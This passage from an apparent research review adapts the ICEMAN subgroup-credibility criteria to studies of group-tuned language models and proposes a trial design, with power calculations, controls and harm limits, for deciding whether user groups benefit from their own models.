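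Preferences varied widely within groups. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to want answers tailored to their race, but only 36% of Black respondents wanted this even for the most popular case, a poem about identity and belonging. A model that used race for every Black user would go against the wishes of most of them. People also disagreed about which topics to personalize. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize work topics, and 9% told it to personalize only work topics.

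Black respondents worried more than White respondents, and women more than men, about both generic and stereotyped answers. Letting these users choose a setting for each topic would address both worries better than a single setting based on their group.

Wang and colleagues conclude that chatbots usually personalize more than users want, except for cuisines and dating apps. They measured personalization as the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones, and compared it with the share of people who wanted a personalized answer. This comparison is weak because the two percentages measure different things. A chatbot that picked films at random would score as highly personalized, and one that gave half of its users perfectly tailored choices from a short list of popular films might score near zero.

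Users' reactions to their own results are more informative. Before the end of the study, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would keep using its memory of past conversations. After seeing the answers, only 26% chose to leave personalization on, and the figures for Gemini were similar. But the study had no comparison group that saw generic answers. The researchers had also told everyone to turn personalization on and had shown them what the companies stored, so some participants may have turned it off to restore their old settings or because of the loss of privacy, rather than because the answers were worse.

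## Criteria for believing a subgroup claim, applied to alignment studies

Most subgroup claims are never retested, so readers have to judge them from the original study. Medical researchers have written checklists for this since the early 1990s. The most carefully developed one, ICEMAN, has five questions for randomized trials, and all five apply to alignment research with some changes.

### From early checklists to ICEMAN

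Yusuf and colleagues (1991) and Oxman and Guyatt (1992) published two of the first sets of criteria. Sun and colleagues noted that by 2009 reviewers were widely using a list of seven. In their 2012 survey of trials, Sun and colleagues used ten criteria. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) describes these ten as an update of the two early sets. Four of the ten are about design, such as whether the researchers planned the analysis and tested few characteristics. Two are about the interaction test. The other four are about context, including whether the researchers predicted the direction of the effect and whether earlier studies agree with it. The list gives no overall score, so each reader has to decide how much a failed criterion matters.

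By 2020, 30 groups had published sets of 3 to 21 criteria for judging subgroup claims, none tested on users first. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues set out to replace them in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, and a panel of experts rated the importance of each. Seventeen potential users then tried drafts of the new instrument on published claims.

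Each question has four possible answers. The table condenses the guidance in the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020). A modifier is a characteristic, such as age, that might change how much a treatment helps.

| Question | Definitely lowers credibility | Probably lowers it, or unclear | Probably raises it | Definitely raises it |
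|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Idea came after the results, or prediction was wrong | Vague prediction | Clear prediction, but no earlier protocol | Prediction in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence support the effect? | It points the other way | Little or none | Limited or indirect | Strong, such as a significant interaction in a related trial |
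| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p > 0.05 | p from 0.01 to 0.05, or no test | p from 0.005 to 0.01 | p ≤ 0.005 |
| Did the researchers test few modifiers? | More than about 10, uncorrected | 4–10, uncorrected, or number unknown | 3 or fewer, no protocol | 3 or fewer in a protocol, or corrected |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Cut point chosen from the data | Origin of cut point unclear | Cut point fixed in advance | Full scale used |

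The first question matters because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. In one trial, researchers predicted that the drug vasopressin would help most in severe septic shock. The estimates instead showed a benefit only in less severe cases, which is harder to believe because it contradicts the prediction.

Earlier evidence matters because chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. One trial found that a low-carbohydrate diet worked better than a low-fat diet for people who secrete a lot of insulin, and worse for people who secrete little (p = 0.01). A previous trial had found a similar interaction (p = 0.02), so the claim gets the highest rating on this criterion.

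The interaction test is graded against three thresholds instead of one, so a p-value just under 0.05 counts for little. In the PLATO trial, the heart drug ticagrelor looked better than its rival on every continent except North America. The p-value for that interaction was 0.05, which gets only the second-lowest rating.

A carotid surgery trial shows why the number of modifiers tested matters. The researchers tested more than 20 characteristics and reported that surgery helped less in patients taking low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomized surgery patients to low or high doses of aspirin, and the low-dose group did better.

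Researchers can also search for a result by trying different cutoffs. In a breast cancer trial, the researchers looked for the cutoff on a genetic score that gave the largest difference between patients above and below it. Choosing a cutoff this way will exaggerate the difference even if the score is unrelated to the drug's effect.

Before answering any of these questions, the reader has to choose one outcome, one scale and one modifier, and check that the researchers measured the modifier before treatment could affect it. A trial of insulin in intensive care reported fewer deaths with intensive treatment among patients who stayed at least three days, but more among those with shorter stays. The treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable.

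### From answers to a rating

The reader finishes by marking a point on a line with four bands. Very low credibility means a probability below 25% that the subgroup effect is real, low means 25–50%, moderate 51–75%, and high above 75%. Schandelmaier and colleagues suggest letting the worst answers set the limit:

- If every answer lowers credibility or is unclear, the rating is very low.
- Two "definitely lowers" answers usually limit it to low.
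- One "definitely lowers" answer, or two "probably lowers" answers, usually limit it to moderate.
- If no answer lowers credibility, the rating is probably high.

For the two lower bands, they advise doctors to use the trial's overall result for every group, and for the upper two, to use each group's own result.

Their completed example is CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients. The drug reduced deaths from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour of injury and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to increase them by 44% after three hours. The interaction had p < 0.0001, yet the rating is only moderate because no earlier trial had shown the pattern and the protocol didn't state the direction the researchers said they had predicted.

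Nobody has checked the percentages attached to the bands against real outcomes. Doing so would require many claims that had been both rated and retested, and Schandelmaier and colleagues doubt there will ever be enough. They also call the thresholds arbitrary and say the p-value thresholds were particularly controversial among the experts.

### How consistently reviewers apply the criteria

Little direct evidence shows whether two people would rate the same claim the same way. Schandelmaier and colleagues had not measured this when they published ICEMAN, though they planned to. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* reports high agreement between two reviewers, but they were judging how strongly researchers had worded their claims, which is easier than judging whether the claims are credible.

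Reviewers commonly work in pairs and settle disagreements by discussion, as Schandelmaier and colleagues planned to do in their survey of cancer drugs. This probably improves the final ratings, but readers don't learn how often the pair disagreed at first. A single reviewer evaluated the subgroup effects in the survey of cancer trials by Sherry and colleagues.

Simple percentages of agreement would also be misleading, because most claims get low ratings. Of the 101 claims in that survey, 94 rated low or very low. In 78 cases, researchers had tested more than ten modifiers without correction or called the analysis exploratory. They had predicted the direction of the effect in only seven. Two reviewers who each put 93% of claims in the bottom two bands at random would still agree 87% of the time on whether a claim belonged there. A useful test of reliability would need plenty of claims near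 the middle of the scale.

In a recent example, Martínez-Puig and colleagues assessed subgroup claims from INCREASE, a 326-patient trial of an inhaled drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. The trial's investigators had made five such claims in later papers, none with a significant interaction. Martínez-Puig and colleagues applied ICEMAN, Sun's criteria and a third checklist, and the claims rated very poorly on all three.

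They also found a significant interaction that the investigators had not claimed. The drug seemed to improve walking distance only in patients with high resistance in the blood vessels of the lungs (p = 0.0009). This effect rated as moderately credible on ICEMAN but doubtful on the third checklist. The tools' ratings agreed for the five weak claims but differed for the one effect that might be worth retesting.

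Even the question about how many modifiers were tested left room for judgment. The investigators had tested seven, which falls in ICEMAN's "probably lowers" range, but Martínez-Puig and colleagues chose "definitely lowers". They also reported that the result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, which another reviewer might have counted in the claim's favor. One of the five claims should not have received an ordinary ICEMAN rating, because it grouped patients by the dose they had reached after four weeks of treatment.

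Checklists can also treat the same result differently. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?*, describe a procedure for Japanese lung cancer guidelines in which an interaction with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.15 is considered "plausible" and reviewed further. A p-value in that range gets the lowest answer in ICEMAN, so readers need to know which checklist produced a rating.

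### What a low rating means

Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN to assess claims that a subgroup effect exists, and they say that claims of no subgroup effect need different criteria. Yet their scale labels very low credibility "very likely no effect modification", which is reasonable only if subgroup effects are rare to begin with. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review that used ICEMAN, gives a very low rating to a difference between rural and mixed areas but is careful to note that the tool is not meant to rule out a true difference.

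Rejecting a subgroup claim because its credibility was rated low can also be risky. Ninomiya and colleagues discuss durvalumab, a lung cancer drug that European regulators approved only for patients whose tumors had at least 1% of a protein called PD-L1. Among patients below 1%, the hazard ratio for death was 1.36, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.34. The subgroup claim has serious weaknesses, because the regulators requested this analysis after the trial and many patients had no PD-L1 measurement. But treating everyone according to the overall result would be risky too, since the interval for patients below 1% includes both a moderate benefit and more than twice the death rate.

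The question about earlier evidence could be unfair to groups that researchers have neglected, because a true claim about a group's needs will look less credible when there is little evidence about the group. Under ICEMAN's suggested limits, a lack of earlier evidence would not by itself rule out a high rating. But neglect can count against the group a second time, because a neglected group usually has few members in the new study too. Its interaction test will then often miss significance, which limits the rating to moderate.

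Reviewers can partly correct for this when choosing which groups to examine. In *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, Whitlock, Eder and colleagues (2017) interview two to four experts before a review and ask which groups they would worry about if everyone got the same recommendation. Whitlock and colleagues also want gaps in the evidence to guide new research. Experts may have the same blind spots as the literature, so alignment researchers should also ask members of the group where the pooled model fails them. Their answers could justify a specific prediction even without earlier studies.

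### The questions for alignment studies

The alignment versions below, including three additional questions, are a proposal made here. They are not part of ICEMAN, and their reliability is unknown.

The best answer to the question about direction is a dated protocol that specifies the groups, the models, the outcome and which group will gain more from which model. For example, researchers might predict that people over 65 will solve more problems with the model tuned to older users, and that younger people will solve more with the model tuned to younger users. A plan to "explore differences by age" would count as vague.

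The strongest earlier evidence would be another experiment in which members of the same groups used matched and mismatched models, and which found an interaction in the same direction. Surveys and stored preference data give limited support, and simulated users give less. Results from an older base model are also indirect evidence, because a newer one may already do what the tuning was meant to achieve.

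The interaction test should allow for correlation among judgments by the same person. A developer who wants to assign models by group must also show a crossover. ICEMAN has no question about crossovers because it was designed to assess an effect's credibility, not its practical importance.

Alignment researchers should count every comparison that could have led to a subgroup claim, not just the modifiers, and correct for the total. They should analyze age, skill or personality on its full scale, or fix the cutoffs beforehand. They should also define beforehand any categories they build themselves, such as regions made up of several countries.

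The first additional question is whether the group itself judged the outcome. In most medical trials, doctors can count deaths without asking patients what they prefer, but whether an explanation is clear or a response is respectful depends on the reader. The best evidence therefore comes from members of the group who don't know which model they are using. A test of what they learned or solved would also count. Scores from a model judge or from people outside the group would make the claim less credible. If people use the model to make something for others, such as an advertisement, the audience can judge its quality, but the people who made it should judge whether the model helped them.

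The second criterion is whether the result holds across training seeds and base models. This question doesn't arise in medicine because two tablets of a drug are nearly identical. A good study would include several runs for each group on at least two base models and count the variation between runs in the standard error. For models adapted by prompting, researchers should vary the prompt's wording as well as the base model.

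The third criterion is that researchers measured group membership consistently. Ideally, the same definition would apply to the people who supplied the training data, the participants in the study and the users of the finished product. A developer who trains on stated ages but later guesses users' ages from their writing would do poorly on this criterion.

Poor answers to these three questions mainly limit what a study can claim. If the group never judged the outcome, the study may show that a model behaves differently but not that the group is better off. If the study used a single model or training run, the finding may apply only to that model or run. If the group labels are inconsistent, the finding may apply only to the people the label identified.

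### Three studies scored

The table applies all eight questions to one claim from each of three studies. Ju and Aral claim that extroverts made worse ads with conscientious agents. Zhao and colleagues claim that models tuned to Democrats and Republicans match their own group's survey answers better than the other group's. Ali and colleagues claim that models tuned on women's ratings are less toxic than models tuned on men's.

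| Question | Ju and Aral | Zhao and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | Probably no: they say the pairings were not fully predictable | Probably yes: tuning on a group's answers should bring a model closer to that group | Probably no: they chose toxicity after seeing the ratings |
| Earlier evidence? | Little: they knew of no earlier experiment | Some: Ali and colleagues had found that tuned models learn differences between groups' ratings | Little: the ratings that suggested the effect also trained the models |
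| Interaction test? | Unclear: corrected p < 0.001, but one person's ads received many ratings | Probably yes: 16 of 20 tests significant after DPO, across all categories | Unclear: p = 0.002 compares two models, not their effects on two groups |
| Few tests, or corrected? | Definitely yes: 25 pairings per outcome, with a false-discovery correction | Probably no: five ways of dividing people | Probably no: three contrasts, chosen from 25 combinations of trait and quality |
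| No arbitrary cut points? | Definitely yes: human traits scored on a full scale | Not applicable: parties are categories | Not applicable: gender is a category |
| Group judged the outcome? | Probably no: other people rated the ads | Definitely no: the outcome was agreement with survey answers | Definitely no: GPT-4o-mini scored the responses |
| Holds across seeds and base models? | Definitely no: one version of GPT-4o | Unclear: four base models, but one training run per version | Probably yes: seven base models, all trained on the same ratings |
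| Membership measured consistently? | Probably yes: one questionnaire, but only two items per trait | Probably yes: survey categories defined the groups throughout | Probably yes: raters gave their own details |

Among these studies, ICEMAN strictly applies only to the one by Ju and Aral, who randomly assigned agents to people. The answers to ICEMAN's first two questions limit the study's rating to at most moderate. A low rating seems fairer, given the doubts about how Ju and Aral treated repeated ratings of the same person's ads.

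The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The personality prompts changed the agents' messages only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures of the intended traits, but the claimed effect on ad quality is 0.39. Those measures covered only messages, and the agents could also edit the ads directly, so a larger effect on the ads is possible. Ju and Aral found in the chat logs that agents in the three worst pairings had pushed back slightly less, but they found this explanation after seeing the results, so it doesn't count as a prediction of the effect's direction.

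The other two studies had no users to randomize. Their tuned models answered fixed sets of prompts, so the ICEMAN questions can guide a reader but cannot produce a formal rating. Zhao and colleagues' results support a claim only about their models' behavior.

Ali and colleagues compared two models on one scale and never compared effects on women and men, so their claim is not a subgroup effect in ICEMAN's sense. The raters also disagreed considerably within each gender. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.38 in both groups. A model tuned on women's ratings therefore reflects an average of quite different views, and many women might not prefer it.

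## A trial design for group-adaptive alignment

Nobody has run the trial proposed below, but most of its parts come from published studies. Suppose the developer of a household finance assistant wants to know whether each of four user groups would be better off with its own model.

### The closest existing trial

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what this developer needs. Its 530 participants had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, a version that also learned an embedding for each person, and a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

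After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points out of 100 higher than the ordinary one, and the pooled model, which was tuned on everyone's choices, 4.3 points higher. Without the pooled model for comparison, the whole 5.8 points would have looked like the effect of personalization, but pooled tuning produced about three quarters of that gain. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference between the personalized and pooled models was not significant when participants ranked the models instead of rating them.

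The experiment did not test a model given another person's embedding, so even the 1.5 points might not depend on having the right person's. The participants had also supplied the training data, whereas a model tuned to a group will mostly serve members who supplied none.

### Groups, predictions and training data

The trial sorts participants into four groups by whether they are under 60 and whether they pass a short quiz on financial terms. Each group is expected to choose its matched model over the pooled one. A mismatch in knowledge is also expected to matter more than a mismatch in age, so older beginners should prefer a model tuned to younger beginners over one tuned to older experts. If they do, the developer may need only two models and no information about age.

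To create the training data, 500 other people from each group choose between responses to the same set of finance questions. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* why the questions should be the same and the people different. They trained a system to categorize news articles using a user's history. Swapping in a random user's history cut accuracy by 10.1 points, but the user's own history raised accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained without any history. Much of the drop came from a change of topic, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when the substitute history was assembled from other users' articles on the same topics.

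The advantage of using a person's own history instead of a similar user's also depended on whether that person was in the training data. It was 3.2 points for people in the training data and 0.65 points for new people (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

Using the same questions for everyone will make the trial understate the benefit of a group's own model if part of that benefit comes from training on questions that only the group's members ask.

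### What each comparison rules out

Every participant uses their matched model and the three comparison models below. All start from the same base model and get the same number of training steps.

| Comparison model | Training data | Explanation that a win for the matched model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All four groups' choices | More tuning on finance questions |
| Mismatched | Another group's choices | General improvement, if every group prefers its own model |
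| Pseudo-group | Choices of 500 people drawn at random from all four groups | Tuning on any small dataset |

The researchers should train the pooled model separately instead of removing the group information from a personalized one. When Romanova and colleagues hid the history from a model trained to use it, the apparent gain from personalization rose from 2.3 to 4.8 points.

The primary comparison should be between each group's own model and the pooled model, even if every group prefers its own model to a mismatched one. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested video recommenders that weigh images, sound and text differently for each user. In one dataset, giving users someone else's weights cut accuracy by 4.64 points, but the personalized weights still did 0.69 points worse than one set of weights for everyone.

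The trial needs the pseudo-group control because tuning on 500 people may change a model differently from tuning on 2,000, whoever they are. Zhao and colleagues suggested this kind of control, and Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) built a similar one for individual users in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*. They shuffled users' training examples into pseudo-users of the same sizes and trained a small add-on module for each. Patterns learned from real users' modules accounted for 54–68% of the changes in new users' modules, while patterns from pseudo-users accounted for 38–54%, so much of the apparent structure appeared even with random groupings. Sui and colleagues used only one random partition per task, so the trial should draw a new pseudo-group for every training run.

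This control also helps explain why a group's own model might lose to the pooled model. If the group's model still beats the pseudo-group model, the group's preferences are probably distinctive and the developer needs more data about them. If it only ties with the pseudo-group model, there is little sign that the group label is useful.

Similar controls have worked in studies with people. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) compared AI support adapted to each participant with versions that were deliberately misaligned or random.

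### What participants do

In each of five rounds, participants ask a finance question of their own, see the four models' responses side by side, talk with each model for a few minutes, and rank the models. The primary outcome is whether they rank their matched model above the pooled one. The ranking also compares the matched model with each of the other two. The researchers should randomize the models' positions on the screen, because participants in PRISM-X ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance. Participants also rate each model from 0 to 100, since a ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another.

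People also tend to choose longer answers. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. The main analysis should not adjust for length, because longer answers may be what a group wants. But if the gain disappears after adjustment, an instruction to write more would take fewer resources than a separate model.

For the delayed outcome, the researchers randomly assign each participant to the matched or the pooled model for two weeks. Participants then make a set of financial decisions without help. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) show why both the delay and the control group matter. They randomly assigned people to a personalized or non-personalized chatbot for five daily conversations about relationships. Participants found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it as the days passed, but personalization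 made no difference to either trend. Without a control group, both trends could have been mistaken for effects of personalization.

After the first day, people with personalized chatbots were also less inclined to follow their chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed for the version personalized from a survey. The chatbots' instructions may have caused some of the initial gap, because the gap also appeared in the version personalized from memory, which had no memories yet.

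### Limits on harm

People can prefer a model because it flatters them. The tuned models in PRISM-X scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. Each group's model therefore has to stay within limits fixed beforehand. For example, compared with the pooled model, it might be allowed to lose at most 2 points of factual accuracy, give harmful financial advice at most 1 point more often, and abandon a correct answer under pressure at most 2 points more often.

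The whole confidence interval has to fall within the limit, because a small test could easily find no significant harm even if there were some. These tests need no participants, so they can be large. Suppose both models answer 4,000 questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference is then 0.5 points. With a one-sided 95% confidence bound, a model with no true loss of accuracy would pass the 2-point limit about 99% of the time.

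The researchers should test each kind of sycophancy separately, since an average would have hidden large changes in 9 of the 52 DPO models that Zhao and colleagues tuned.

### How many people

With four groups, a Bonferroni correction sets the significance level at 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for each. For 80% power, the true win rate has to be 3.34 standard errors from 50%. To detect a win rate of 55%, the trial needs

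n = 3.34² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,115 independent judgments per group

Each person gives five judgments of each comparison. If any two of these have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, which gives

1,115 × 1.8 / 5 ≈ 402 people per group

That is 1,608 people in total. The correlation is a guess, and a pilot study should check it because a value of 0.4 would raise the number to 580 per group. By comparison, *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) had 70 people in each of three conditions, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation across the whole sample.

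The true effect may be smaller than 5 points. Participants' first choices in PRISM-X suggest that the personalized model would beat the pooled one in about 53% of direct comparisons. With 402 people per group, the proposed trial would have only about 27% power to detect an effect of that size, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,260 people per group. Planning for a 55% win rate makes sense if the developer has decided that a smaller gain would not justify maintaining four models.

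For the delayed outcome, about 200 people per group use each model. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations within one group, or 0.14 across all four groups, at the 5% significance level.

### Several training runs

The figure of 402 assumes that every training run produces an equally good model. Romanova and colleagues found that even repeating a run with the same seed changed accuracy by a point. The trial should therefore train each model ten times with different seeds and randomly give each participant one run of every model. The variance of a group's win rate is then

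0.25 × design effect / number of judgments + σ² / number of runs

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true win rate between runs. If σ is 2 points, a trial with one run per model and 402 people per group has only 31% power. Using ten runs per model raises power to 72%, and also increasing each group to 489 people restores it to 80%.

Three runs would be too few to measure this variation well. Romanova and colleagues found a 0.9-point drop with substitute histories. When they resampled runs and users, the interval was 0.1 to 1.8, but a standard interval based on their three runs was −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

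### A group too small to recruit

Suppose the researchers find only 60 older beginners. Their 300 judgments carry about as much information as 167 independent ones, so the trial has an 11% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The researchers could proceed in three ways, none of which fully solves the problem.

Asking each person for 20 judgments instead of five raises the power only to 18%. Shrinkage would use data from the other groups, but with only 60 people the estimate would come mostly from those groups' choices.

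An exploratory claim is usually the most honest choice. If the 60 people prefer their own model 55% of the time, the researchers can report the 95% interval of 47% to 63% and keep recruiting through community organizations.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, provide a way to check in advance whether a trial is hopeless. They derive the minimum size of equal groups for testing whether every group gains. Two yes-or-no characteristics make four groups, and at a 55% win rate, wins exceed losses by 10 points. For an error rate of 25%, averaged over false positives and false negatives, the formula gives

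log(1 + 4 × 4 × 0.5²) / log(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 162 independent judgments per group

With fewer people, even the best possible test would exceed that error rate in the worst case. A sample of sixty people barely passes this check, which shows that passing it guarantees little. In a hospital dataset of 13,337 patients, Cornelis and colleagues found that no test could reliably detect an improvement of 0.2 percentage points in every group.

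### The decision rule

The protocol should state what the developer will do after each possible result.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every group prefers its matched model to all three alternatives, within the limits on harm | Give each group its own model |
| Only some groups do | Give those groups their own models and everyone else the pooled model |
| One model serves people at least as well on average as matching does | Consider giving everyone that model |

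To claim that particular groups benefit, the developer needs p < 0.0125 in each comparison. The threshold can be p < 0.05 in each group if the claim is that all four benefit, because that claim fails if any one group fails. If the true win rate over the pooled model is 55% in every group, all four groups pass that comparison about 70% of the time. They are less likely to pass if they must also beat the other two models, so the developer should not treat one narrow miss as proof that a group gains nothing.

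The developer should check for a better single model before adopting either of the first two decisions. Suppose all four groups prefer their own models to the pooled one 56% of the time, but the other three groups like the model tuned to younger beginners as much as their own. Plain explanations may suit everyone, and the developer could use that model without asking about age or knowledge.

To make this check possible, the researchers randomly choose which of the other three groups' models each participant sees as the mismatched one. They use ratings from half of the participants to choose the best single model, then estimate the matching gain by comparing that model with matching on the other half. If a small group would lose substantially from the single model, the developer should keep a separate model for it, even if the average favors one model for all.

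Suriyakumar and colleagues look for significant evidence that a group does worse with its own model, but note that a developer may instead require a significant gain before using group information. The stricter standard fits this trial because users have to reveal their age and take a quiz. Suriyakumar and colleagues also connect this to consent, because people who would get worse service by reporting their group truthfully have a reason to withhold or misstate it.

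### Preregistration and reporting

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish the predictions, training recipe, outcomes, limits, analysis code and decision rule. They can test the code by planting group preferences of known strength in simulated data, as Zheng and colleagues did for their recommenders. They should also plan for missing data. In PRISM-X, 6.7% of conversations had technical errors. Akbulut and colleagues analyzed 992 of the 1,381 people who completed their intake survey. At that rate, the proposed trial would need about 2,720 people at intake to analyze 1,956.

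Researchers can change a preregistered analysis, but they need to tell readers. Akbulut and colleagues had planned to analyze people's comfort with seeking advice separately for each kind of adviser. They instead used one model that tested the differences between advisers directly, and disclosed the change and their reasons.

Medicine has a standard for reporting trials, CONSORT, most recently updated in *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Its core is a participant flow diagram and a 30-item checklist, which has new items on data sharing, public involvement and harms (ECRIN, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). Under CONSORT (2025), researchers report how many people they assigned, treated and analyzed in each arm, why people left, and why the trial ended. They also describe the intervention as they actually delivered it. For a language model, this means reporting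 the exact weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and the number of failed responses.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT, adds items specific to AI systems, including the version used, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors. SPIRIT-AI does the same for trial protocols. Both were written for medical AI, so alignment researchers would need to add details about training seeds and who supplied the preference data.

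### Cost

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for a four-round session that took 52 minutes. At that rate, five rounds would cost about £13 per person, and another hour to measure the delayed outcome would cost £12. The total for 1,956 people would be about £49,000, before platform fees, staff, computing and training data. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that plans to maintain four models. A smaller developer could test one group first and limit its claim to that group.

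Simulated users would be cheaper than real participants, but they are unreliable at comparing personalized and pooled models, which is what the trial most needs them to do. When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants, it broadly recovered the models' overall ranking, but it reversed the order of the personalized and pooled models when it judged the real conversations. It also identified a participant's favorite model only 40% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

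### Models that change before the trial ends

A developer may replace the base model before the trial's results appear. Ju and Aral recruited their participants in October 2024 and published the final version in 2026, by which time the GPT-4o agent they had tested was long out of date. Recruiting the 1,258 people took only four days, so most of the delay came from other stages. Researchers running the trial should freeze every model during it and publish the main result as soon as they finish the registered analysis.

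The old result is only indirect evidence about a new base model, but the training data may still be useful. After two years, 92% of the PRISM-X participants agreed that their original description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. The developer could retune the new base model on the same data and run a smaller trial with 100 people per group. If we ignore variation between training runs, the trial would have about 90% power to detect an average gain of 5 points across the four groups, but not enough power to confirm the gain in each group.

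### A group's right to choose

Some people may want a model tuned to their group whatever the trial finds. Speakers of a minority language, for example, may value a model their community controls even if it solves no more problems than the pooled one. The trial can't settle whether they should have it. Its results should determine which model people get by default and what the developer may claim about benefits, but they aren't a reason to forbid a group-tuned model.

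A group's members may also disagree, so each user should choose for themselves. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 when it was based on their explicit choices and stated preferences, and at 53 when it was inferred from data such as demographics or chat history. A developer could offer every user all the models that pass the limits on harm, show them the measured results for people like them, and let them switch at any time. Members of each group should also help choose the trial's outcomes and limits, because they may care about something the developer didn't think to measure.
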